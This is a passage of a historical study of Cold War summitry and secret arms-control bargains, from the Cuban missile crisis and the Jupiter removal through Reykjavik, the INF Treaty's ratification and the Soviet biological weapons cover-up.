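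Neither superpower could change Castro's mind. The State Department's *Circular telegram 807, October 31* instructed American diplomats to urge other governments to threaten Cuba with a break in relations, or at least to protest. *Cable from Dutch Embassy, Havana (Boissevain), 2 November 1962* reported that Castro repeated his refusal in a speech on 1 November. After that, he could not have given way without embarrassment.

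Khrushchev badly needed Castro to accept inspection, because the American pledge not to invade Cuba depended on it, and this was one of three priorities for Mikoyan's trip (National Security Archive, 2012). Mikoyan sought a compromise in which Latin American ambassadors already in Havana would do the inspecting. Castro rejected every form of inspection and told Mikoyan that if the Soviets found this unreasonable, they could consider themselves free of their obligations and Cuba would resist alone. Khrushchev had about 42,000 military personnel on the island and supplied its most powerful weapons, but he could hardly force inspectors on Cuba because he wanted to keep it as an ally.

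Khrushchev told Kennedy on 20 November that he had never promised inspection on Cuba's behalf. This claim had some basis, since his message of 27 October had made entry to Cuba subject to its government's permission, and his acceptance the next day referred back to that message. But Kennedy's terms required UN observation, and Khrushchev had accepted them without asking Castro. He also argued that counting missiles at sea was a better check, because the Americans saw them leave instead of only seeing crews take them apart. It was a better check on the missiles aboard the ships, but it could not show whether others remained hidden on the island or stop new ones from arriving later.

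Kennedy used the gap to weaken his own promise. On 20 November he said that there would be peace in the Caribbean if all offensive weapons left and stayed out "under adequate verification and safeguards", and if Cuba did not export aggression. The next day, in his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), he told Khrushchev that there need be no fear of an invasion "while matters take their present favorable course". Khrushchev had hoped for a firmer promise, and on 11 December he asked Kennedy to register the commitments with the UN. He wrote that he expected the guarantee to hold "not only in the period of your stay in the White House". Kennedy replied that he still needed adequate assurances about weapons and about Cuba's conduct.

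Negotiators in New York worked on the wording until 7 January 1963 but, as Garthoff notes, never agreed on it. The memorandum to Nixon described the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down", although the Soviet missiles had stayed out and the United States had not invaded.

### Fifteen missiles in Turkey and thirty in Italy

Kennedy had a similar problem with Turkey. Bernstein explains in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that, under an October 1959 agreement, Turkey was to own the Jupiter missiles themselves. Robert Kennedy had promised nothing about the 30 Jupiters in Italy. But the official reason for removing the missiles was that they were obsolete and vulnerable, and it would have sounded odd to apply that reason to Turkey and not Italy.

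At a NATO meeting in Paris in mid-December, McNamara proposed to the Italian and Turkish defence ministers that the United States replace the Jupiters with Polaris missiles on American submarines in the Mediterranean, which an enemy would find much harder to destroy. Italy's minister, Giulio Andreotti, was receptive, but Turkey's, İlhami Sancar, feared that his country would feel alone. On 27 December Kennedy asked McNamara what he was doing to get the missiles out, and McNamara pressed for a start by 1 April. Officials planning the talks agreed to speak of replacing the missiles, never of withdrawing them, and not to describe 1 April as a deadline.

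Italy took about six weeks to agree. Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani came to Washington in January 1963 and asked Kennedy and McNamara whether they had made a trade with the Soviet Union. Both denied it. Fanfani governed with the support of the Socialists, who opposed any nuclear weapons in Italy, so he insisted that the submarines not be based there. He also wanted a part in a proposed NATO nuclear force. Kennedy accepted these terms, and Fanfani's cabinet approved the agreement on 24 January.

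Turkey was slower. Its foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, announced in January that his government accepted the change, but he admitted to the American ambassador that the military had the "final word". The Turks wanted their own men aboard the submarines, but Washington refused. American officials offered early delivery of F-104G fighter-bombers if Turkey first agreed to dismantle the Jupiters.

Meanwhile the administration was about to cut military aid to Turkey to $120 million. Burr and Nuti quote a State Department warning that the Turkish military would regard this as a "sudden and catastrophic decline". The department reversed the cut and authorised General Robert Wood, who ran the Pentagon's military aid programmes, to discuss equipment worth up to $150 million without mentioning any figures. Wood spent 10 to 13 March with the Turkish General Staff. He also agreed that a Polaris submarine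 would visit Izmir. An American official who travelled with him later reported that there would be "no stalling" by the Turkish military.

The United States exchanged formal notes with Italy on 22 March and with Turkey in April. Crews began dismantling the missiles in Italy on 1 April and in Turkey on 15 April, the day after the submarine *Sam Houston* reached Izmir. McNamara wrote to President Kennedy on 25 April that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday" and that the last warhead would leave that Saturday. The last missile came down almost six months after Robert Kennedy's conversation with Dobrynin, about four weeks later than the longest period he had mentioned would have allowed.

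### The effects of secrecy

Secrecy kept the people most likely to object from learning of the bargain until it was too late to stop it. Several of Kennedy's own advisers had argued during the crisis that trading the Jupiters would betray an ally, and Congress and the NATO allies might well have said the same. In January 1963 Rusk assured a Senate subcommittee that the removal had nothing to do with Cuba, but some, including Senator John Stennis, did not believe him. The Turks negotiated hard over what they would get in return, but they did not know that Kennedy had already promised Khrushchev he would remove the missiles, so they could not use that promise to demand more. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had led Turkey during the crisis, told its parliament that his government had learned in 1963 that there had been a deal.

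But secrecy also meant that most of the officials who had to carry out the promise didn't know about it, and some of them worked against it. In November 1962 two State Department officials drafted a memorandum for Rusk that argued for keeping the Jupiters in place or postponing their removal. McNamara put the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why, because "I'm not going to tell you". The removal went ahead because Kennedy and McNamara kept pushing for it.

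Khrushchev had few ways to hold the Americans to their promise. His missiles were gone by 20 November, five months before the last Jupiter came down, and he had no document to show anyone. He could have exposed the promise, as Yarhi-Milo's argument about secret concessions suggests, and Robert Kennedy's fear for his career shows that this would have done damage. But exposure would also have released the president from the promise, if Bundy's account of the warning is right. The threat of exposure was therefore more useful to Khrushchev than exposure itself.

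The promise was also easier to keep because Kennedy already wanted the Jupiters out. Khrushchev later called the pledge "symbolic" because the missiles were obsolete. That Kennedy kept it is therefore weak evidence that a secret oral promise could bind a president to do something he would rather not do.

The promise had no legal force, and it might well have gone unkept if Kennedy had died that winter. Johnson would have become president without knowing about it. Rusk, McNamara or Bundy could have told him, but nothing would have obliged him to honour it, and he would have had to decide whether to spend money and lose Turkish goodwill to keep Kennedy's promise.

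## What letters and summit meetings contributed

Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban crisis by letter and through go-betweens, without meeting. Leaders who deal with each other directly, in writing or in person, can make trades that their officials usually cannot, such as giving way on missiles to gain something on nuclear tests. A delegation works under instructions from its capital, often on a single subject. A leader can change those instructions on the spot, and can hear from his counterpart what the other side wants and fears. None of this depends on release authority, since a prime minister can do the same in a fishing dispute.

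### Vienna, the letters and the test ban

The only meeting between Kennedy and Khrushchev went badly. In Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961, they agreed that Laos, where each side backed a faction in a civil war, should be neutral, but on little else. Khrushchev threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany, which would have put Western access to West Berlin in East German hands. He would accept no more than three inspections a year on Soviet territory under a nuclear test ban, and regarded any more as spying. Many historians think he came away from the meeting mistakenly believing that Kennedy was weak, which may have made him readier to send missiles to Cuba the next year.

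That September Khrushchev began a private correspondence with Kennedy, whose press secretary received the first letter inside a folded newspaper. Because neither man meant to publish these letters, each could try out a position without being held to it. But they could also misunderstand each other. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had called such a number acceptable. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. Washington later came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not raise his offer. He also had to bargain at home, as in Putnam's model. He complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, that he had talked his own ministers into accepting three and now looked foolish.

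The JFK Library notes that the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow the ordinary channels were. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed an agreement to set up the hotline, a teletype link rather than the red telephone shown in films. The hotline sped up messages, but it could not make a leader's promises easier to believe or carry out.

The test ban came next. Officials had been negotiating since October 1958 but were stuck on inspections, because instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would meet in Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which his government had rejected when the United States and Britain proposed it in August 1962. This avoided the dispute over inspections, because each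 side could detect tests in the air, under water and in space from outside the other's territory.

Khrushchev opened the Moscow talks himself on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, dropped a proposed exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and obtained a clause that let a state withdraw. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, but Harriman promised only to consult America's allies about it.

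The leaders got their treaty quickly because they gave up the hardest part, a ban on underground tests. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in 1996 and is still not in force (von Hippel, 2026, *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*).

Kennedy and Khrushchev reached all these agreements after their only meeting had failed. Their record suggests that leaders can come to trust each other without meeting in person.

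### Geneva, November 1985

Reagan and Gorbachev also began with letters. Reagan wrote on 11 March 1985, the day Gorbachev became General Secretary, and invited him to Washington. They met in Geneva that November with no draft agreement and low expectations.

Most of their argument concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on ballistic-missile defences, some of them based in space. Gorbachev feared that such weapons could strike the Soviet Union or shield the United States after it had struck first. Reagan thought they would make nuclear missiles useless, and he offered to share them. Neither persuaded the other. The National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005) argues that Gorbachev nonetheless learned that Reagan's attachment to SDI came from a personal horror of nuclear war, not from the arms industry. The two leaders agreed in principle to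 halve their strategic arms, the long-range weapons that could reach each other's territory, and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

At Geneva, Gorbachev also overruled his own delegation. On the last night Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, reported that the Soviet negotiators would not accept certain points in the joint statement. Gorbachev left the room, and within fifteen minutes the problem was resolved. This is Gorbachev's account, but he gave it a year later in front of Reagan and Shultz, and the American notes record no objection from either.

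### Reykjavik, hour by hour

In September 1986 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to propose "a quick one-on-one meeting" in Iceland or London. He told his staff to prepare a position that could produce a breakthrough. American officials expected so little that they warned Reagan he would have to "smoke him out", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*.

Reagan and Gorbachev talked for ten hours over two days at Reykjavik, according to the session times in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Each side kept its own record. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) compare the two records in *The Reykjavik File* and find differences in wording and detail but no direct contradictions.

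At 10:40 a.m. on Saturday 11 October, Gorbachev presented a package under which the two countries would halve their strategic arms and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe. For at least ten years, neither would withdraw from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and both would keep work on space weapons inside laboratories. He also dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French nuclear forces, as the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records.

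At 3:30 p.m., Reagan read out a prepared reply full of ceilings and sub-ceilings. Gorbachev gave him a sheet of data on both arsenals and proposed to cut every category in half. When Reagan suggested that experts study the idea, Gorbachev answered that this was not a matter for experts, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He said that leaving it to them would mean going back to the Geneva negotiators and the "porridge" both sides had eaten for years. He still agreed that experts should meet that evening.

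The experts began at 8 p.m. and worked overnight for ten hours. They agreed on the outline of a 50 percent cut in strategic arms but could not settle what to do about Soviet medium-range missiles in Asia. The American team largely kept arguing from its own proposals of the previous January instead of responding to what Gorbachev had said that morning.

When the leaders met at 10 a.m. on Sunday 12 October, they settled the question of medium-range missiles in Asia themselves. Gorbachev accepted a limit of 100 warheads on these missiles in Soviet Asia and none in Europe, while the United States could keep 100 on its own territory. Reagan agreed at once. The two leaders then deadlocked on missile defence and nuclear testing.

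Later that morning Gorbachev asked why American cinemas showed almost no Soviet films, when half the foreign films in Soviet cinemas were American. Reagan had just agreed a number for Soviet warheads in Asia, but he could not make a similar commitment about films. He answered that private companies distributed them and that the government could not order theatres to show them. The exchange is in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session.

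At 3:25 p.m., each side had a short text covering ten years, with a 50 percent cut in strategic arms in the first five. In the second five, the Soviet text would eliminate all remaining strategic arms, including bombers, while the American text would eliminate only ballistic missiles. The Soviet text would confine tests of space-based defences to laboratories, and the American one would allow whatever testing "is permitted by the ABM Treaty", a phrase the two governments read differently. Reagan imagined himself and Gorbachev returning to Iceland as old men, each with his country's last missile, and throwing a party for the whole world.

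At 5:30 p.m., after an hour's break, Reagan and Gorbachev tried to work out why one text said "strategic offensive arms" and the other "ballistic missiles". Reagan said he had received a message that the Soviets cared mainly about missiles. Then he said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." They agreed that their negotiators in Geneva would draft a treaty for Gorbachev to sign in the United States. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final session records this exchange.

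Gorbachev then returned to missile defence and insisted on the word "laboratory". Reagan refused. He said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI and would be badly hurt at home. He thought Gorbachev did not have this problem because Soviet critics went to jail. Gorbachev replied that if he allowed tests in space, he would be called a fool in Moscow. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour, and Gorbachev refused. They parted at 6:50. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, a Soviet record, includes among Reagan's last words a complaint that Gorbachev had never wanted an agreement. The American notes omit this complaint and record the two men exchanging regards to Nancy Reagan.

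Reagan and Gorbachev were less close to abolishing nuclear weapons than the story suggests. Gorbachev had made limits on missile defence a condition from the first morning, and it was still unmet when Shultz spoke. The two sides agreed on abolition in a few sentences, partly because they were trying to clear up confusion over wording. Nobody had consulted the allies that American nuclear weapons protected.

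Both governments also changed their positions after the summit. On 3 November Reagan signed a directive on how to follow it up, which kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out what he and Shultz had said about eliminating all nuclear weapons. On 30 October the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow SDI tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton think that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms, too late for a deal. That may overstate how much he had accepted, because Reagan had refused to rule out tests in space. But within three weeks Gorbachev had given up the demand over which the summit had failed, that SDI tests be confined to the laboratory.

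### From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty

Gorbachev's package included the missiles covered by the INF Treaty, so the agreement on them failed when the package did. On 25 February 1987, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the missiles from the package. Yakovlev argued that Reagan was weak after the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, that the American right was strong, and that Moscow had to show it was serious if it wanted any treaty before Reagan left office. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February.

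Shultz met Gorbachev in Moscow in April. According to the Soviet record, as summarised by the National Security Archive (2019), Gorbachev accepted for the first time the elimination of both medium-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide. Shultz does not seem to have taken this in, most likely because his instructions did not cover it, and the offer had to wait until NATO adopted the same position in June. Although Shultz was one of the most powerful officials in Washington, he could not do what Reagan had done in a moment at Reykjavik.

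At the same meeting Gorbachev gave up the Oka, a new Soviet missile whose range, by Soviet figures, was only 400 kilometres and so below the treaty's limit. He could do so because he kept out of the room the person most likely to object, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. Akhromeyev normally attended such talks. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, invited him only to the part after the concession, and nobody told him what had been conceded. The next day's press reports suggested that he had attended the whole meeting.

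Reagan also overruled Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads. But West Germany owned shorter-range Pershing missiles of its own, and, as with the Jupiters in Turkey, the president could not simply order their removal. By Reagan's account, it took a private appeal from him before Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to scrap them once the American and Soviet missiles had gone.

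How quick was all this? The answer depends on the date from which one starts counting.

| Treaty | Official talks opened | Leaders stepped in | Signed | Official talks before that | From leaders' step to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 31 October 1958 | 10 June 1963, Kennedy announces the Moscow talks | 5 August 1963 | 4 years 7 months | 56 days |
| INF, from Reykjavik | 30 November 1981 | 11 October 1986 | 8 December 1987 | 4 years 10 months | 423 days |
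| INF, from the separate offer | 30 November 1981 | 28 February 1987 | 8 December 1987 | 5 years 3 months | 283 days |

The test-ban figure understates how long the leaders took, because they had been writing to each other about tests long before June 1963. The official years for the INF Treaty include a gap of more than a year in the talks after the Soviet delegation walked out in late 1983. Even so, "quickly" describes only the last stage of each negotiation.

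The leaders were also choosing from what officials had already prepared. American and British negotiators had proposed a partial test ban eleven months before the Moscow talks, and Reagan had offered in November 1981 to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviets dismantled theirs. Officials kept working after the leaders stepped in, because two leaders could not write the rules for inspecting missile bases in a weekend. According to a CIA copy of an American negotiating history, the last official round on the INF Treaty ran from 23 April to 6 December 1987, two days before the signing.

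### Trust, judgement or economic strain

Scholars disagree about whether the meetings changed anything. The political scientists Marcus Holmes, in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), and Nicholas Wheeler, in *Trusting Enemies* (2018), think they did. Holmes draws on neuroscience to argue that people read each other's intentions better in person, from expression and tone as well as words. Wheeler argues that two leaders can form a bond and then stop assuming the worst about each other. Both use Reagan and Gorbachev as a leading case.

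Keren Yarhi-Milo is more cautious, arguing in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) that leaders judge an opponent by vivid personal impressions and their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies look mainly at the opponent's weapons. A November 1987 memorandum fits her argument well. In it, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, predicted that Gorbachev would accept only arms cuts that protected Soviet advantages. Gorbachev was about to sign a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Reagan, who had met Gorbachev, did not share Gates's view and turned out to be right. But vivid impressions can also mislead, as they did when Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and thought he could rely on Hitler's word.

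Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), emphasize Soviet economic decline. On this view, a Soviet leader had to cut the cost of the rivalry, whoever the American president was and however well the two got on. The records partly support this view. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country could not revive until it was free of the arms race. At Reykjavik, when Reagan complained that the Soviets were not buying enough American grain, Gorbachev told him that they lacked the money because oil prices had fallen.

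Economic strain explains why Gorbachev wanted agreements, but it explains less well which ones he made. The Oka missile had only just entered service and was expensive to destroy, so giving up 239 of them saved little. A defender of the economic view could answer that Gorbachev conceded the Oka to get larger cuts in strategic arms, which he hoped to sign in 1988 and which would have saved more. Von Hippel instead gives part of the credit to the mass movements against nuclear weapons in Western Europe and the United States.

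The General Staff had a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons basically ready by the summer of 1985, before Gorbachev had met Reagan, so the idea did not come from a summit. It held the plan back until after the Geneva summit, where Gorbachev discovered that Reagan also wanted abolition. Gorbachev then took up the plan with enthusiasm. This suggests that the meeting affected what he did with a plan he had not asked for, but it does not show that he trusted Reagan. On the flight home from Reykjavik, he told his aides that he was more of an optimist than before and that Reagan was not entirely free to decide. Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had a "caveman outlook". He may have meant what he told his aides and said the rest to please the Politburo, or the reverse.

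Better evidence would be judgements of Reagan's intentions that the same Soviet officials wrote before and after each meeting, including some officials who attended and some who did not. Holmes and Wheeler would have a strong case if only those who attended changed their minds. If all of them changed at the same time, something other than the meeting was probably responsible. For the economic explanation, the most useful papers would be Soviet estimates of how much each concession would save, with dates that show whether Gorbachev saw them before making the concession. Comparing Gorbachev with earlier Soviet leaders would help less. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko faced much the same economy and made no such concessions, but they never met Reagan and both were seriously ill for much of their time in office. Some of the estimates may be in the General Staff's archives, which were still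 closed to Savranskaya and Blanton.

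## What turned leaders' promises into lasting obligations

A leader who has reached an agreement with a rival still has to turn it into something that his own state and the next leader will keep. International law makes the first step, consenting to a treaty, easy. Under Article 7 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can consent for their state without "full powers", a document authorising someone to act for the state. Anyone else needs this document unless the governments concerned usually do without it.

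Article 27 also bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. Article 46 makes an exception if the leader's consent broke a fundamental domestic rule about who can consent to treaties, and if the breach would have been obvious to any government acting in good faith. Suppose a US president ratified a disarmament treaty without asking the Senate. The Senate's role is a fundamental rule, and foreign diplomats know about it. But presidents make most international agreements as executive agreements, without a two-thirds Senate vote, so the other government could say it thought this was one of them.

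Domestic constitutions are more demanding. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The Soviet constitution of 1977 left ratification to the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the standing body of the parliament, and China's constitution leaves it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Neither body was set up to defy the party leadership. In practice, Soviet treaties needed the consent of the Politburo and, on arms control, the military.

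The INF Treaty raised a minor question under Article 7. Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1987 as General Secretary of the Communist Party, when he was neither head of state nor head of government. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, opened his campaign against the treaty by claiming that a party official had no authority to sign for the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. The argument was weak, because Leonid Brezhnev had set a precedent by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as party leader in 1972, and because the INF Treaty would bind neither state until both ratified it.

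### What Kennedy paid for the test ban

Before the Moscow talks of July 1963, the main American opponents of a test ban were military officers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told McNamara that an earlier American draft would not be in the national interest. They feared that the Soviet Union would run tests too small to detect while the United States obeyed the ban.

On 9 July, six days before the talks opened, Kennedy discussed the Chiefs with McNamara, Johnson and General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007) quotes the tape. Kennedy worried that the Chiefs might meet and formally declare even a ban on atmospheric tests to be a threat, and that their declaration might leak while his envoy was in Moscow. "God we would be in a terrible shape," he said. He did not mind them testifying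 against a treaty later, once he had made his own case for it.

Kennedy signed the test-ban treaty before asking for support, and this changed at least one general's answer. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, testified that he would probably have advised against the treaty if it had still been a proposal, but he recommended ratification because the United States had already signed it. The other three Chiefs said they would probably have supported it even as a proposal, according to the newspaper report *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* in Papers Past.

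The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* shows how they talked themselves round. They had set four conditions:

- The Soviet Union must have no significant lead in weapons technology that the treaty would stop the United States from overcoming.
- Successful cheating must not seriously change the military balance.
- Withdrawal must be uncomplicated.
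- If the treaty fell short on technology or cheating, it must bring compensating advantages elsewhere.

The treaty did fall short on technology. The Chiefs believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests, while the Soviets could erode the American lead in small weapons by testing underground. They thought the diplomatic benefits made up for this, because the treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They were satisfied with the withdrawal clause, which required three months' notice. They worried most that the West would grow complacent.

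Their support depended on four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-staffed weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly, and better means of detecting violations.

Kennedy then promised all four in public. The Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, had suggested that a letter might calm doubtful senators. In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Besides the safeguards, they covered Cuba, East Germany and nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. At former President Eisenhower's suggestion, he also declared that the treaty in no way limited the commander in chief's authority to use nuclear weapons. Release authority therefore came up in the debate as something Kennedy had to protect from the treaty, and nobody argued that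 it gave him the power to make a treaty.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September, after almost three weeks of floor debate (dates from Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). The vote was 80 to 19, with 14 more votes in favour than the treaty needed. Kennedy had won a legal obligation that would outlast him. In return, he had committed the country to vigorous underground testing, which made a complete ban harder to reach.

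### The INF Treaty in the Senate

Ronald Reagan started from a stronger position than Kennedy. A poll published a week after the signing put his approval at 58 percent, the highest since the Iran-Contra scandal broke. But Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, among others, attacked the treaty for removing nuclear weapons from Europe while leaving the Soviet Union ahead in conventional forces.

The Senate reviewed the treaty at length. According to Reagan (1988), his officials appeared at more than 70 formal hearings and answered over 1,300 written questions. He also gave senators the negotiating record, in 31 bound volumes. Two committees found problems that the administration had overlooked, and the final debate had to wait several days while Shultz went back to Geneva to settle them with Shevardnadze, his Soviet counterpart.

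Most of the dispute over the INF Treaty was about who could interpret it. Reagan's administration had tried to reinterpret the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow tests of his missile defence programme, long after the Senate had approved it on a stricter understanding. To prevent a repetition, Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, proposed a condition that no president could change the interpretation of the INF Treaty that the Senate had accepted unless the Senate agreed. The condition passed by 72 votes to 27, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*. After the treaty was in force, Reagan replied that the Senate could not alter the Constitution in this way, but that he had no intention of reinterpreting the treaty.

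Gorbachev had reason to welcome Byrd's condition, because Byrd, a domestic rival of Reagan's, was offering to hold Reagan to his word. Congress had similarly constrained the negotiators Schelling described.

The Senate consented to the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Reagan was already on his way to meet Gorbachev in Moscow, and Alan Cranston, a Democratic leader, had warned that arriving without a ratified treaty would embarrass the president. Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents there on 1 June.

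### SALT II, signed and never ratified

Jimmy Carter had been unable to get the second strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II, through the Senate. He and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). It would have limited each side's long-range missiles and bombers until the end of 1985. The Foreign Relations Committee backed it by 9 votes to 6, short of the two-thirds share it would need in the full Senate. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the White House (1980) announced on 3 January that Carter still thought the treaty served national security but had asked Senate Majority Leader Robert Byrd to delay it. The Senate never took it up again.

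Carter commanded every American missile that the treaty covered, so he could have limited their number by order. In practice, the two governments did something similar by promising to respect the limits without ratification. This arrangement lasted until May 1986, when Reagan declared that he would no longer base decisions on "a flawed SALT II Treaty", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. By then the treaty would have expired even if it had been ratified. The Senate's failure to ratify it therefore did not set off a rush to build missiles, but it left each president free to decide whether to comply.

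### Gorbachev and his generals

Gorbachev spent much of 1987 overcoming or bypassing the military's objections to the INF Treaty, although no Soviet general had a vote on it. He had begun to reduce the generals' standing when he took office. A CIA assessment, *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), notes that he left senior officers out of his predecessor's funeral and kept the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, as a candidate member of the Politburo, although the two previous ministers had been full members.

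The most resented concession was the Oka missile, also called the SS-23, which Gorbachev had agreed to give up in April without Akhromeyev's knowledge. Two days after meeting Shultz, he told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", and the National Security Archive finds no mention of the concession in the record. He did not announce it to the Politburo until 9 July.

Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". At the end of May, Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, whom Savranskaya and Blanton describe as more loyal and less ambitious. Officers who tried to reopen the question over the summer and autumn faced threats of party discipline. By Akhromeyev's own account, the military gave in about a week before the Washington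 summit.

In October, Akhromeyev presented papers to the committee that ran Soviet arms control policy. They put the Oka's real range, with a modification, at up to 600 kilometres, above the treaty's lower limit. The drafters advised against telling the Americans. If the papers were right, the treaty should have covered a modified Oka anyway, so Gorbachev had conceded rather less than his critics said.

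None of this was visible when the Supreme Soviet considered ratification. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says* reported that Akhromeyev told the Supreme Soviet's panel the treaty would free "tens of thousands" of soldiers for other duties, that a general estimated the savings at more than $80 million, and that every witness endorsed the treaty.

Kennedy had won his generals' support with safeguards, but Gorbachev gave his generals very little, and the resentment lasted. Three weeks after the signing, members of the General Staff's own treaty department met to complain about how the leadership had negotiated. *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024), an article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs, still lists the Oka among the treaty's asymmetric reductions. The loss of the Oka gave Soviet and then Russian officers and weapons makers a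 lasting argument against the treaty.

### The biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The next year General V. I. Ogarkov set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes, to keep developing them despite the ban. Biopreparat posed as a civilian organisation, and the convention gave foreign inspectors no right to visit.

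The West had suspicions, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where the affected district lay downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The first good inside evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to his obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), he described secret laboratories with several thousand staff working on anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola and other diseases. He also told the British about genetically engineered strains. The Spectator (1993) reported in a profile that he had learned only after defecting that his work broke a treaty. This is his own account, and it served his interests, but if true, it means the programme hid its illegality even from the head of one of its institutes.

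*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, to trace a dispute within the government over the Soviet response. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft proposing to tell the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and to exchange some information. Defence Minister Yazov objected on 10 January that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day and apologised for "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members added that the deputy minister responsible for the draft had no right to disclose such things, although he had sent it to only 15 people, all of them inside the system.

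On 14 May the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a memo that Gorbachev had requested about the programme. Hoffman calls the memo very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another, including to their president.

George H. W. Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in the Soviet Union a few days later, and her briefing covered biological weapons, according to a file list from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. A press account, *planning a plague*, reports that both leaders told him how much the West knew. It quotes an unnamed senior American official: "We just wanted the program to end." The official also recalled assuring Gorbachev that nobody wished to embarrass him. The account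 dates the ambassadors' protest a month too early, so other details may be wrong too, but its outline agrees with the other evidence.

The concealment went on. At the end of July officials met in Zaikov's office to write talking points for Shevardnadze. On 1 August he told the US secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

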